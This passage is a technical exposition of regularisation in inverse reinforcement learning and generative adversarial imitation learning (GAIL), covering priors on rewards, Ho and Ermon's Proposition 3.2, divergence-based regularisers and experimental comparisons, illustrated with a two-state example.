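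With a constant ψ, the MAP estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ho and Ermon prove that the resulting policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert. They add that this is not useful in practice, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the sample, and a policy that matches the sample exactly can never visit them. If the expert could have taken an action but didn't, maximum likelihood pushes that action's relative cost towards infinity, which a Gaussian prior prevents.

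### Where more data doesn't help

We give the four rewards in the two-state example independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of squares is 2 for the true reward, 0 for the zero reward, and 1.62 for a third candidate, which gives a reward of 0.9 for each arrival in R.

The prior makes the zero reward e^(2/2) ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the true one. But each demonstration favours the true reward by a factor of about 2.5 on average, so after ten demonstrations the combined factor is almost 10,000 and the prior's preference hardly matters.

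The prior also makes the arrival reward e^(0.38/2) ≈ 1.21 times as probable as the true one. These two rewards are shaped versions of each other, so the ratio stays at 1.21 however many demonstrations there are. If ψ instead stays fixed at half the sum of squares, the prior sharpens with the number of demonstrations, N, and the ratio grows as 1.21^N.

A weaker prior doesn't solve the problem. If we raise the variance from 1 to 100, the ratio falls to 1.002, so the prior gives the two rewards almost equal probability. But a MAP estimate picks the reward with the highest posterior probability, however small the margin, and among the compatible rewards the most probable is the same for every variance. Multiplying ψ by a tiny constant therefore almost eliminates its effect on the policy, but ψ still selects the same reward among the compatible ones.

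Even without a regulariser, something has to select the reward. Suppose we store the reward as a table and improve it by gradient ascent on the likelihood. The likelihood doesn't change along shaping directions, so gradient ascent leaves that part of the reward at its initial value. If we start from zero, we reach the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares, just as with a very weak Gaussian prior. If we start elsewhere, we generally get a different reward. The initial values are therefore an implicit prior, even though ψ is constant.

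A regulariser does guarantee a single answer if it is curved enough. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) study linear dynamics and quadratic costs with no randomness in the policy, so the expert's behaviour can't reveal the scale of the cost. They prove that the regularised problem has a unique solution if ψ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. They present this as eliminating the ambiguity. That seems right if the aim is a well-defined answer, but a different strongly convex ψ would generally give a different cost.

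### Loosening the constraints

We can derive the same penalties without any beliefs about rewards by loosening the maximum-entropy constraint F(π) = F(E). Exact equality is too strict because, in practice, F(E) is a sample average.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, faced this problem when estimating where bird species live from climate maps and lists of sightings. Many species have a hundred or fewer recorded locations. If the model has a feature for every possible temperature threshold, matching the sample's averages exactly gives probability zero to every temperature at which nobody recorded the bird. They therefore allowed the model's averages to differ from the sample's, and proved that each way of relaxing the constraints is equivalent to a penalty on the feature weights. Allowing feature j a tolerance of βⱼ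 is equivalent to a penalty of Σⱼ βⱼ|θⱼ|, which corresponds to a Laplace prior. Penalising the squared mismatch, divided by 2α, is equivalent to a penalty of (α/2)·Σⱼ θⱼ², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

The reason is easy to see with one feature. The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to θ is F(E) − F(π), where π is the soft-optimal policy for θ. With a penalty of αθ²/2, the best θ satisfies

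F(E) − F(π) = αθ.

In the two-state example with α = 1, θ is 0.64 and the policy's count is 5.76, which is 0.64 below the expert's 6.40. With a penalty of β|θ| and a positive θ, the condition is F(E) − F(π) = β, so the policy's count is below the expert's by exactly the tolerance β. For β = 0.5, the count is 5.90 and θ is 0.71. If β is 1.90 or more, the coin-tossing policy's count of 4.5 is already within the tolerance, so θ is exactly zero.

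Dudík and colleagues interpret the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior, but they choose its size on other grounds. For n features with values between 0 and 1 and m independent samples, they set

β = √(ln(2n/δ)/(2m)),

which is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no sample average is further than β from the true average. With 22 features and δ = 0.05, β is 0.18 for 100 samples and 0.018 for 10,000. This measures how noisy the averages are and doesn't depend on which weights are plausible. It also shrinks more slowly than 1/m, so the corresponding Laplace prior becomes narrower as data accumulate, though slowly enough for the data to win in the end.

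Their guarantees limit how much worse the fitted model can predict than the best model of the same form. Applied to demonstrations, the same reasoning would support a regulariser as protection against overfitting, but not as a way to choose among shaped rewards, because those all predict the expert's behaviour equally well.

### Keeping the whole posterior

A MAP estimate keeps only the peak of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combined a prior with the expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. Even with enough data, this distribution still covers all the compatible rewards that the prior doesn't exclude.

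In the two-state example, suppose we use the same four Gaussian priors with variance 1 and know the expert's policy perfectly. The difference d = V(R) − V(L), which the policy does not determine, then has a Gaussian posterior with a standard deviation of 0.74. The true value, d = 1, and the log-policy reward, d = 0, are both within one standard deviation of the posterior mean. A MAP estimate would return a single value of d without indicating that more demonstrations can't reduce the uncertainty.

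Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest average return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. In the example, the posterior is symmetric and its mean is also its peak, so the Bayesian agent and the MAP agent would behave identically even under new dynamics. The full posterior is useful for goals beyond maximising the average, such as avoiding plans that would be terrible under some of the compatible rewards, or deciding whether to ask the expert another question before acting. It depends on the prior no less than the MAP estimate does, since its width of 0.74 comes from the prior variance we chose.

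The posterior over rewards is also harder to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's approach uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in relatively simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduces the computation needed for each step of the walk and presents the first method of this type for continuous spaces. Variational inference is faster, but it approximates the posterior within a family of distributions that the modeller must choose beforehand.

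### Domain knowledge as a regulariser

Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood view, unlike feature matching, still makes sense when the reward is a neural network rather than a weighted sum of features. But a network has many more parameters than a typical list of features, so it needs a stronger prior.

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained networks with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters to represent the costs of simulated robot tasks, using 20 to 32 demonstrations. They argue that the usual regulariser, a penalty on large parameters, is often insufficient for a network because some parameters affect the cost far more than others. They instead used two terms that penalise the behaviour of the cost along trajectories.

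The first term is the sum of squared changes in slope,

[(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²,

where xₜ is the robot's state at step t. A trajectory with costs 9, 6, 3, 0 has no penalty, while one with costs 9, 9, 0, 0 has a penalty of 81 + 81 = 162. In Bayesian terms, this is a Gaussian prior on changes of slope, and it expresses the belief that costs vary smoothly over time.

The second term is for tasks in which the robot must reach a target, such as putting a plate in a rack. Finn and colleagues reason that a demonstrator typically makes steady progress in these tasks, so the cost should fall at every step of a demonstration. Their formula is the sum of max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)². As printed, it penalises only rises of more than 1 per step, which is more lenient than the strict decrease they describe.

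The network's architecture also restricts the cost, which depends on the robot's motor commands only through a fixed penalty on their squared size. The rest of the cost depends on the state. Like hand-picked features, the architecture acts as a uniform prior on a class of costs, and it rules out most shaped versions of a cost before either regulariser applies.

Finn and colleagues tested their method without each penalty on simulated tasks of reaching for a goal and inserting a peg in a hole. The smoothness penalty significantly improved performance in all four settings, and without it the robot failed to insert the peg. The second penalty helped in three of the four. These results are good evidence that the penalties help a robot do the task, but they don't show whether the learned cost is the right one. In another experiment, a real robot learned to pour almonds into a cup. The policy learned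 together with the cost succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time for new cup positions, but a policy trained from scratch on the finished cost succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. They conclude that for complex skills such costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally.

### Where the analogy fails

A prior is a probability distribution, so its total must be 1. With a constant ψ, exp(−Nψ) is the same positive number for every cost, and the total is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper but often use it anyway, because a few observations usually make the posterior proper. For example, a flat prior on the length of a table gives a bell-curve posterior after one measurement. In inverse reinforcement learning, a flat prior never gives a proper posterior, because the posterior remains flat along shaping directions. It therefore has no mean and no unique MAP estimate. The smoothness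 penalty in guided cost learning also gives an improper prior, since adding 100 to every cost leaves the penalty unchanged.

A probability density also depends on how we parameterise the reward, whereas a penalty doesn't. Suppose the prior is flat on p, the probability that the expert goes to R, and we have one demonstration with a count of 6.40. The most probable p is 0.711, which corresponds to θ = 1. The same prior is not flat when written as a density for θ, and the most probable θ is 0.82. Neither answer is wrong, because the peak of a density moves when we stretch the scale. More data remove this discrepancy, but not the corresponding one along shaping directions. A quadratic penalty on the rewards selects the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares, whereas a quadratic penalty on the values V(s) selects V = 0, which gives the log-policy reward. Both penalties correspond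 to Gaussian priors centred on zero, so calling a prior Gaussian is not very informative unless we specify which quantities are Gaussian.

Finally, a prior has to be independent of the data, and some regularisers are not. Finn and colleagues compute the penalty on rising costs from the demonstrations, so it has no direct effect on the cost of states that the demonstrator never visited. They compute the smoothness penalty partly from trajectories that the robot generates during training, so it changes as the policy improves. Both penalties are convex in the cost for a fixed set of trajectories, and Ho and Ermon's theory requires only convexity. Ho and Ermon's own regulariser for GAIL also depends on the demonstrations, because it is an average over the expert's state-action pairs.

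## How does the cost regulariser in generative adversarial imitation learning work?

The regulariser ψ penalises some cost functions more than others. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a cost function with ψ and then optimising a policy for it gives a policy close to the expert's, where ψ determines how closeness is measured. An algorithm can therefore skip inferring the cost function and train the policy directly to be close to the expert's. Ho and Ermon wanted to skip this step because inverse reinforcement learning required a lot of computation, and researchers often judged its results by the policy rather than the cost function.

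### Costs as prices

With a constant ψ, the method looks for the occupancy measure with the highest entropy among those that equal the expert's:

minimise −H(ρ) subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every s and a.

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and H(ρ) is the discounted entropy of the policy that has occupancy measure ρ. Only one ρ satisfies the constraints, so the solution is obvious, but the multipliers are not. Lagrange's method gives each state-action pair a multiplier c(s,a):

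−H(ρ) + Σ c(s,a)·(ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)).

For a fixed c, minimising this expression is the problem that a soft-optimal agent with cost c solves. The costs are therefore the multipliers, or dual variables, of an occupancy-matching problem, just as the reward weights were for the feature-matching problem.

Suppose the cost starts at 0 everywhere in the two-state example. The soft-optimal policy then chooses each action with equal probability, and its discounted visits differ from the expert's as follows.

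| State and action | Expert | Coin tosser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 1.04 | 2.75 | +1.71 |
| L, move | 2.56 | 2.75 | +0.19 |
| R, stay | 4.55 | 2.25 | −2.30 |
| R, move | 1.85 | 2.25 | +0.40 |

Dual ascent, the method that adjusted the reward weights until the feature counts matched, changes each cost in proportion to these differences. In this example, it lowers the cost of staying in R and raises all the other costs. Ho and Ermon note that the 2008 algorithm for taxi routes is a form of dual ascent. The drawback is that every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

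### Proposition 3.2 and its proof

For a general convex ψ, Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 states that inferring a cost and then finding its soft-optimal policy gives the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ,

ψ*(x) = max over c of (x·c − ψ(c)),

where x·c is the sum of x(s,a)·c(s,a) over all pairs. With x = ρ_π − ρ_E, x·c is the amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's. So ψ* is the largest excess that any cost function can find in the learner's behaviour, after we subtract the penalty on that cost function.

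The proof begins by replacing policies with occupancy measures, because expected cost is linear in ρ but not in π. For example, an agent that never leaves L makes no visits to R, and an agent that always leaves L and then stays in R makes 9. Averaging their policies gives an agent that leaves L half the time and makes 8.18 visits to R, whereas averaging their occupancy measures gives 4.5 visits. The valid occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of one linear equation per state, so the average of two valid ones is also valid, and the set is convex. It is also compact, because total visits always equal 1/(1 − γ).

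The entropy, written as a function of ρ, is

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log(ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b)).

The log-sum inequality implies that the entropy H of an average of two occupancy measures is at least the average of their entropies, with equality only if both belong to the same policy. Different occupancy measures always belong to different policies, so H is strictly concave on the set of valid occupancy measures.

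Now define

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ c(s,a)·(ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)).

Inverse reinforcement learning minimises L over the occupancy measure ρ for each cost c, then selects the cost c̃ that makes this minimum largest. The proposition's formula instead maximises L over c first, which gives −H(ρ) + ψ*(ρ − ρ_E), then selects the occupancy measure ρ_A that minimises this expression.

The order generally matters because the second choice can depend on the first. But the minimax theorem guarantees that both orders give the same value if the set of ρ is convex and compact, L is convex in ρ, and L is concave in c. L is convex in ρ because H is concave and the other terms are linear or constant. The proof needs ψ to be convex so that L is concave in c.

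Since the two values are equal, (ρ_A, c̃) is a saddle point, meaning that neither choice can be improved while the other stays fixed. So ρ_A minimises L(ρ, c̃). The soft-optimal policy for c̃ also minimises L(ρ, c̃), because the terms without ρ do not affect which ρ is the minimiser. H is strictly concave, so there is only one minimiser and the two policies are the same.

The last step fails without the entropy term. If ψ is constant, the zero cost then solves the inference problem, and every policy is optimal under it. The direct formula would still return only the expert's policy. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, state a similar result for any concave policy regulariser and describe the solution as an equilibrium of a game between costs and policies. But a zero regulariser is also concave, so concavity alone can't guarantee that optimising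 the inferred cost returns the right policy.

The proof also assumes that a best cost exists. A reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper asked them to state Slater's condition, a standard requirement for duality arguments. For constant ψ, this condition means that the expert gives every action a positive probability. Otherwise, the relative cost of an action the expert never takes can rise without limit, so no best cost exists.

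### Distances between feature counts

The older apprenticeship learning algorithms allow only costs in a class built from features f₁, …, f_d, so for them ψ* is the largest excess cost under any cost in the class.

Abbeel and Ng's class consists of the weighted sums Σ wᵢfᵢ whose weight vector w has length at most 1. The excess cost is then w·(F(π) − F(E)), where F(π) and F(E) are the feature counts of the learner and the expert. It is largest when w has length 1 and points in the direction of F(π) − F(E), so ψ* is the Euclidean distance between the two feature counts.

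Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's class of cost functions consists of weighted averages of the features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number, so ψ* is the agent's largest excess over the expert in any single feature. It is not a distance, because it can be negative. Suppose the only feature is 1 in L and 0 in R. An agent that always goes to R makes 1 visit to L and the expert makes 3.60, so ψ* is −2.60, lower than the expert's own value of 0. That makes sense if being in L really is bad, but it means the agent is trying to beat the expert rather than imitate it.

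Multiplying every cost in either class by α multiplies ψ* by α. This has the same effect on the policy as dividing the entropy weight by α.

### The regulariser behind GAIL

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows any pattern of costs but still works with limited data. Their choice, ψ_GA, is infinite unless every cost is negative. Otherwise, it is the expert's expected discounted total of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

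The penalty g(c) is lowest at c = −log 2 ≈ −0.69, where it is 1.39. It rises to 2.45 at c = −0.1 and to 5.01 at c = −5. So on the expert's state-action pairs, ψ_GA mainly discourages costs near zero and more gently discourages very low ones. It does not penalise the cost of pairs the expert never visits, as long as that cost is negative.

To find the conjugate, write ψ_GA as Σ ρ_E(s,a)·g(c(s,a)) and substitute:

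ψ_GA*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of Σ [(ρ_π − ρ_E)·c + ρ_E·c + ρ_E·log(1 − e^c)].

The term −c in g cancels −ρ_E·c, which leaves ρ_π·c + ρ_E·log(1 − e^c) for each pair. Now let D = e^c, which lies between 0 and 1 because c is negative. Each pair contributes the maximum over D of

ρ_π·log D + ρ_E·log(1 − D).

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that must tell the learner's pairs from the expert's, where D is the probability it gives to the learner. Setting the derivative ρ_π/D − ρ_E/(1 − D) to zero gives

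D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E).

With this D, the total is

Σ [ρ_π·log(ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E)) + ρ_E·log(ρ_E/(ρ_π + ρ_E))].

Replacing ρ_π + ρ_E in the denominators with the average of the two measures adds log 2 to each logarithm and turns the sum into the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon define it. This divergence is 0 if the learner and the expert have the same occupancy measure and positive otherwise. So ψ_GA* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus 2·log 2/(1 − γ), which is 13.86 in the two-state example. This constant doesn't depend on the policy, so we can ignore it when choosing a policy.

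### Other divergences

The same cancellation works for a whole family of distances. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_E·f(ρ_π/ρ_E),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show that the right regulariser is the expert's expected total of f*(c) − c, where f* is the conjugate of f. As before, the −c cancels, and each pair contributes

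ρ_E · max over c of [(ρ_π/ρ_E)·c − f*(c)].

The maximum is the conjugate of f*, which is f itself, so the sum is D_f.

For example, f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the learner to the expert. Its conjugate is f*(c) = e^(c−1), so the penalty is e^(c−1) − c, and the best cost is c = 1 + log(ρ_π/ρ_E). Unlike ψ_GA, this regulariser allows positive costs, but the penalty on them grows exponentially. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the reward used in AIRL corresponds to this divergence.

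All f-divergences compare how often the learner and the expert visit each state-action pair, without accounting for how similar different pairs are. Suppose the expert always stops a car exactly at a line, while one learner always stops a centimetre past it and another always stops ten metres past it. Neither learner ever stops where the expert does, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's stopping places is the same for both.

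Xiao, Herman and colleagues (2019) address this in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* by allowing only 1-Lipschitz costs, meaning that the costs of two state-action pairs differ by no more than the distance between the pairs. The conjugate is then the Wasserstein distance between the occupancy measures. If we think of the measures as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance moved.

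The modeller has to choose the distance between state-action pairs. If a different state and a different action each add 1 to the distance, the coin tosser in the two-state example is 2.49 from the expert. If a different state adds 10 instead, the coin tosser is 19.6 away. Using the Lipschitz class as a prior on costs assumes that similar situations have similar costs, and the chosen distance defines what "similar" means.

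Xiao and colleagues also work backwards from the Wasserstein distance to a regulariser,

ψ(c) = max over valid ρ of [c·(ρ − ρ_E) − W(ρ, ρ_E)],

where W is the distance. Shaping a cost adds the same amount to c·ρ for every valid ρ, so this ψ gives all shaped versions of a cost the same penalty. The Lipschitz class doesn't, because shaping can make a smooth cost steep. Both regularisers lead to exactly the same policy, so even if we know which distance an algorithm minimises, we can't tell which of the shaped costs its regulariser prefers.

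The next table compares the expert with the coin tosser and with the agent from the feature-matching example that always leaves L, stays in R about 55 per cent of the time and has the expert's feature count. The only feature is 1 in L and 0 in R. For the Wasserstein distance, two state-action pairs are 1 apart if they differ in either state or action, and 2 apart if they differ in both.

| Regulariser ψ(c) | ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) | Coin tosser | Always leaves L |
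|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 if the occupancy measures are equal, otherwise infinite | infinite | infinite |
| ½·Σ c² | ½·Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)² | 4.20 | 2.17 |
| 0 for weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, otherwise infinite | Distance between feature counts | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0 for weighted averages of features, otherwise infinite | Largest excess in a single feature | 1.90 | 0 |
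| ψ_GA | Jensen-Shannon divergence (constant left out) | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0 for Lipschitz costs, otherwise infinite | Wasserstein distance | 2.49 | 2.08 |

Which learner is the better imitator depends on the regulariser. With the feature classes, the second learner counts as a perfect imitator. But it has the larger Jensen-Shannon divergence, mainly because the expert sometimes stays in L and the second learner never does.

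All these distances compare discounted visits, so late behaviour has little influence. With γ = 0.9, a visit at step 50 counts about 0.5 per cent as much as a visit at the start. Jarboui and Perchet argue that this favours policies that imitate the expert only in the short term, and they propose giving more weight to future states.

### The algorithm

GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λH(π). Computing the divergence exactly would require the occupancy measures, which are unknown in large environments, so Ho and Ermon train a neural network as the classifier D. The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. Each iteration has three steps:

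1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to increase the average of log D on the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce its expected total of the cost log D, minus λ times its entropy.

The third step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update. The algorithm never solves a full reinforcement learning problem for a fixed cost, because the cost changes after every policy update.

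For the coin tosser in the two-state example, the best discriminator gives D = 0.73 for staying in L (cost −0.32), 0.52 for moving out of L (−0.66), 0.33 for staying in R (−1.11) and 0.55 for moving out of R (−0.60). Staying in R has the lowest cost, so the next policy will do it more often. As the learner approaches the expert, D approaches ½ everywhere and the differences in cost disappear.

Papers label the discriminator's output differently, which often causes confusion. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is high for the learner's pairs, and the reward is −log D. Many later papers make D high for the expert's pairs, so the same reward becomes −log(1 − D). Ghasemipour and colleagues use the later labelling but describe GAIL's reward as log D instead of −log(1 − D). Both rewards are higher for pairs that the expert visits relatively often, but −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always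 negative. The sign can matter a lot if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They used TRPO to train an expert on each task's true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. The baselines were behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state, and two apprenticeship learning algorithms that used the feature classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire.

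On the harder tasks except Reacher (moving an arm to a target), GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance with nearly every amount of data, where 0 per cent is the score of a random policy. On Humanoid it matched the expert with 80 trajectories, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60 per cent even with 240. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the expert scored 4,228 and a random policy −70. GAIL scored between 3,034 and 4,133, but both algorithms with feature classes did worse than random, scoring between −2,053 and −6,252. These two algorithms had done well on the pole-balancing task, so their failure on Ant fits Ho and Ermon's explanation that a restrictive class can't represent complex behaviour.

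On Reacher, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL with little data. With four trajectories, it scored −11, compared with −67 for GAIL without an entropy term and −43 for a random policy.

GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts. On Humanoid, for example, it used 1,500 iterations with 50,000 state-action pairs each. The reliability of training is hard to judge from these results because Ho and Ermon report only the variation between trajectories for five of the nine tasks. For the other four, Reacher and the three simplest tasks, they averaged over seven training runs. Xiao and colleagues later reported that their Wasserstein method came close to the expert on all nine tasks with a single demonstration.

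### The entropy term in practice

The proof of Proposition 3.2 relies on the entropy term, but Ho and Ermon set its weight, λ, to zero on every task except Reacher. On Reacher with four trajectories, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 improved the score from −67 to −32, a statistically significant difference. One reviewer suggested giving entropy a smaller role in the theory, since the experiments hardly used it.

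If the aim is imitation, there is good reason to keep λ small, because the entropy term λH pulls the learned policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random. Suppose the expert chooses once between two actions and picks the better one 71 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the policy that minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λH picks it only 57 per cent of the time. With λ = 0, the minimising policy is exactly the expert's.

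The imitation objective therefore still has a unique solution without the entropy term. But a policy that optimises the final cost need not then be the expert's, so the proposition no longer justifies treating the discriminator as a cost inferred by inverse reinforcement learning that we could optimise again from scratch.

### Which choices matter

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods outperform behavioural cloning when there are few demonstrations. One possible reason was the direction of the KL divergence, since AIRL's direction heavily penalises a learner for doing things the expert never does, while behavioural cloning's penalises it for missing things the expert does. To test this, they built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that uses the same direction as behavioural cloning. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a running task, behavioural cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043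 and FAIRL 7,924. They conclude that the advantage comes from matching the states the expert visits, not just its actions in those states. This is persuasive because the gap between the adversarial methods and cloning is so large, although they used only three training runs per setting.

A much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), suggests that technical details can matter more than the divergence. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Whether and how the algorithm rescaled its observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward. The FAIRL reward did much worse than the others, probably because it contains an exponential and can become extremely large.

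The sign of the reward also mattered. In several tasks an episode ends early if the robot falls over, so a reward that is always positive encourages the agent to stay upright whether or not it imitates the expert, and one that is always negative encourages it to fall. GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but this advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added an "absorbing state" that lets the agent go on collecting learned rewards after an episode ends. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from the reward's sign rather than from imitation.

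Most implementations also regularise the discriminator network. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, much like a Lipschitz constraint, worked best overall. General-purpose techniques such as weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, were almost as good. On the four easiest tasks, explicit regularisation made little or no difference. Without explicit regularisation, a very low learning rate for the discriminator helped and may have acted as a regulariser. In practice, the prior on costs therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on ψ_GA.

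In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, but GAIL's worked best with human demonstrations. Regularising the discriminator also mattered more with human demonstrations. They suggest that GAIL has an advantage here because the Jensen-Shannon divergence it uses is bounded, which limits the penalty for each mismatch when a learner may be unable to match human behaviour exactly. They had human data for only two tasks, so this is tentative.

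The best reward for training a policy may not correspond to any f-divergence. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to propose and refine formulas that turn the log ratio x = log(ρ_E/ρ_π) into a reward. After 200 candidates, the best was

½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This reward always lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, which is typical of nearly random behaviour, it is about 0.002, while GAIL's reward is still 0.13. Chirra and colleagues think that GAIL's reward for such poor behaviour makes its training noisier.

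The new formula beat GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL on most measures in environments that the search had not used. But it beat GAIL in only three of five discriminator regularisation settings, one of which was no regularisation. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to a valid f-divergence. The f-divergence recipe therefore gives no cost regulariser for it, and the formula's success is evidence about how to train a policy, not about which costs are plausible.

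## Which single cost do these regularisers select?

Proposition 3.2 of Ho and Ermon identifies the policy that each regulariser ψ leads to, but not the cost. This limitation matters to anyone who plans to reuse the cost.

With a constant ψ, every compatible cost is a solution, so in the two-state example d = V(R) − V(L) can have any value. A strictly convex ψ gives a unique cost. If two different costs tied for best, their average would have a strictly lower penalty and at least as high a likelihood, so neither could be the best.

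### The price of uniqueness

When a regulariser selects a unique cost, that cost generally doesn't explain the expert's behaviour exactly. If it did, the learned policy would have the expert's occupancy measure, and the two policies would have the same expected total under every cost function. The selected cost would then be the one with the lowest penalty, whatever the expert had done. For a quadratic penalty this is the zero cost, whose soft-optimal policy in the two-state example chooses actions uniformly at random. So unless the expert is soft-optimal for the lowest-penalty cost, the learned policy must differ from the expert's, and the returned cost explains the learned policy instead.

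In the earlier example of a single choice, GAIL's regulariser ψ_GA with λ = 1 lowered the probability of the better action from the expert's 71 per cent to 57 per cent. The costs of the two actions then differ by 0.29, the gap that makes 57 per cent soft-optimal. The gap would have to be 0.9 to make the expert's 71 per cent soft-optimal.

The same reasoning limits what Cai and colleagues can get from their strongly convex regulariser ψ. The regulariser makes the cost unique, but they assume ψ is zero when they argue that the learned policy equals the expert's. If the cost were unique and the two policies were also equal, the cost would be the minimiser of ψ, and the demonstrations would not have influenced it.

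### The smallest compatible cost

We can nearly get both by making the penalty very weak. Let ψ(c) = (α/2)·Σ c² and write c_α for the cost it selects. Let c₀ be the compatible cost with the smallest sum of squares. No cost has a higher likelihood than c₀, so the sum of squares of c_α must be at most that of c₀. As α goes to 0, the penalty on c₀ vanishes, so the likelihood of c_α must approach the maximum. The limit is therefore c₀, because no other compatible cost has a sum of squares that small.

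To find this cost in the two-state example, it helps to write the compatible rewards as

r = b + d·[in R] + 0.9·(1 − d)·[goes to R],

where b is any constant and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The true reward has d = 1 and pays only for being in R. The log-policy reward has d = 0 and pays only for going there. Values in between pay for both.

The best b makes the average reward zero, so the task is to find the d that minimises the variance across the four state-action pairs. Each bracket is 1 for two of the four pairs, and the brackets are uncorrelated, so the variance is

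¼·[d² + γ²(1 − d)²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = γ²(1 − d), or

d = γ²/(1 + γ²) = 0.81/1.81 ≈ 0.448.

If we shift the reward so that staying in L gives 0, moving to R gives 0.50, staying in R gives 0.94 and moving out of R gives 0.45. With the best constant added to each reward function, the sum of squares is 0.45 for this one, 0.81 for the log-policy reward and 1 for the true reward. A squared penalty is smaller for two moderate rewards than for one large reward, so this rule attributes the expert's preference for R partly to being there and partly to moving there. The formula gives a value below ½ for every discount factor, so a vanishing quadratic penalty never selects the true reward in this example.

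### The canonical least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues state a similar rule explicitly. They start from the log-policy reward λ log π(a|s) and add f(s) − γE[f(s')], where f is any function of the state. They choose the f that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run. They call the result the canonical least-squares reward.

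The terms f(s) − γE[f(s')] form a linear subspace of the possible rewards, and the method subtracts from the log-policy reward its projection onto that subspace. The remainder is orthogonal to every such term, so no shaping can make it smaller. The size of f(s) − γE[f(s')], measured with the expert's long-run frequencies, is at least 1 − γ times the size of f, so two different choices of f can't lead to the same reward, and the solution is unique.

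The two-state expert goes to R with probability 0.711 from either state, so in the long run it spends 71.1 per cent of its time there. The two brackets are again uncorrelated and have equal variance, this time 0.711 × 0.289. The variance of the reward is therefore smallest at the same d as before, about 0.448.

Real demonstrations reveal the policy only approximately. Belomestny and colleagues first estimate it by penalised maximum likelihood from a single trajectory of N steps, then take logarithms and project. They prove that, with high probability, the average squared error of the resulting reward is at most of order

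λ²·[Δ + τ·C/N].

Here Δ measures how well the best policy in the modeller's chosen class fits the expert, including any penalty on that policy. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the expert's state barely depends on where it started. C grows with the complexity of the policy class and only logarithmically with N. The bound also has a factor that grows as the smallest action probability in the class shrinks. The projection doesn't amplify errors in the logarithm of the policy, because projecting a vector never makes it longer.

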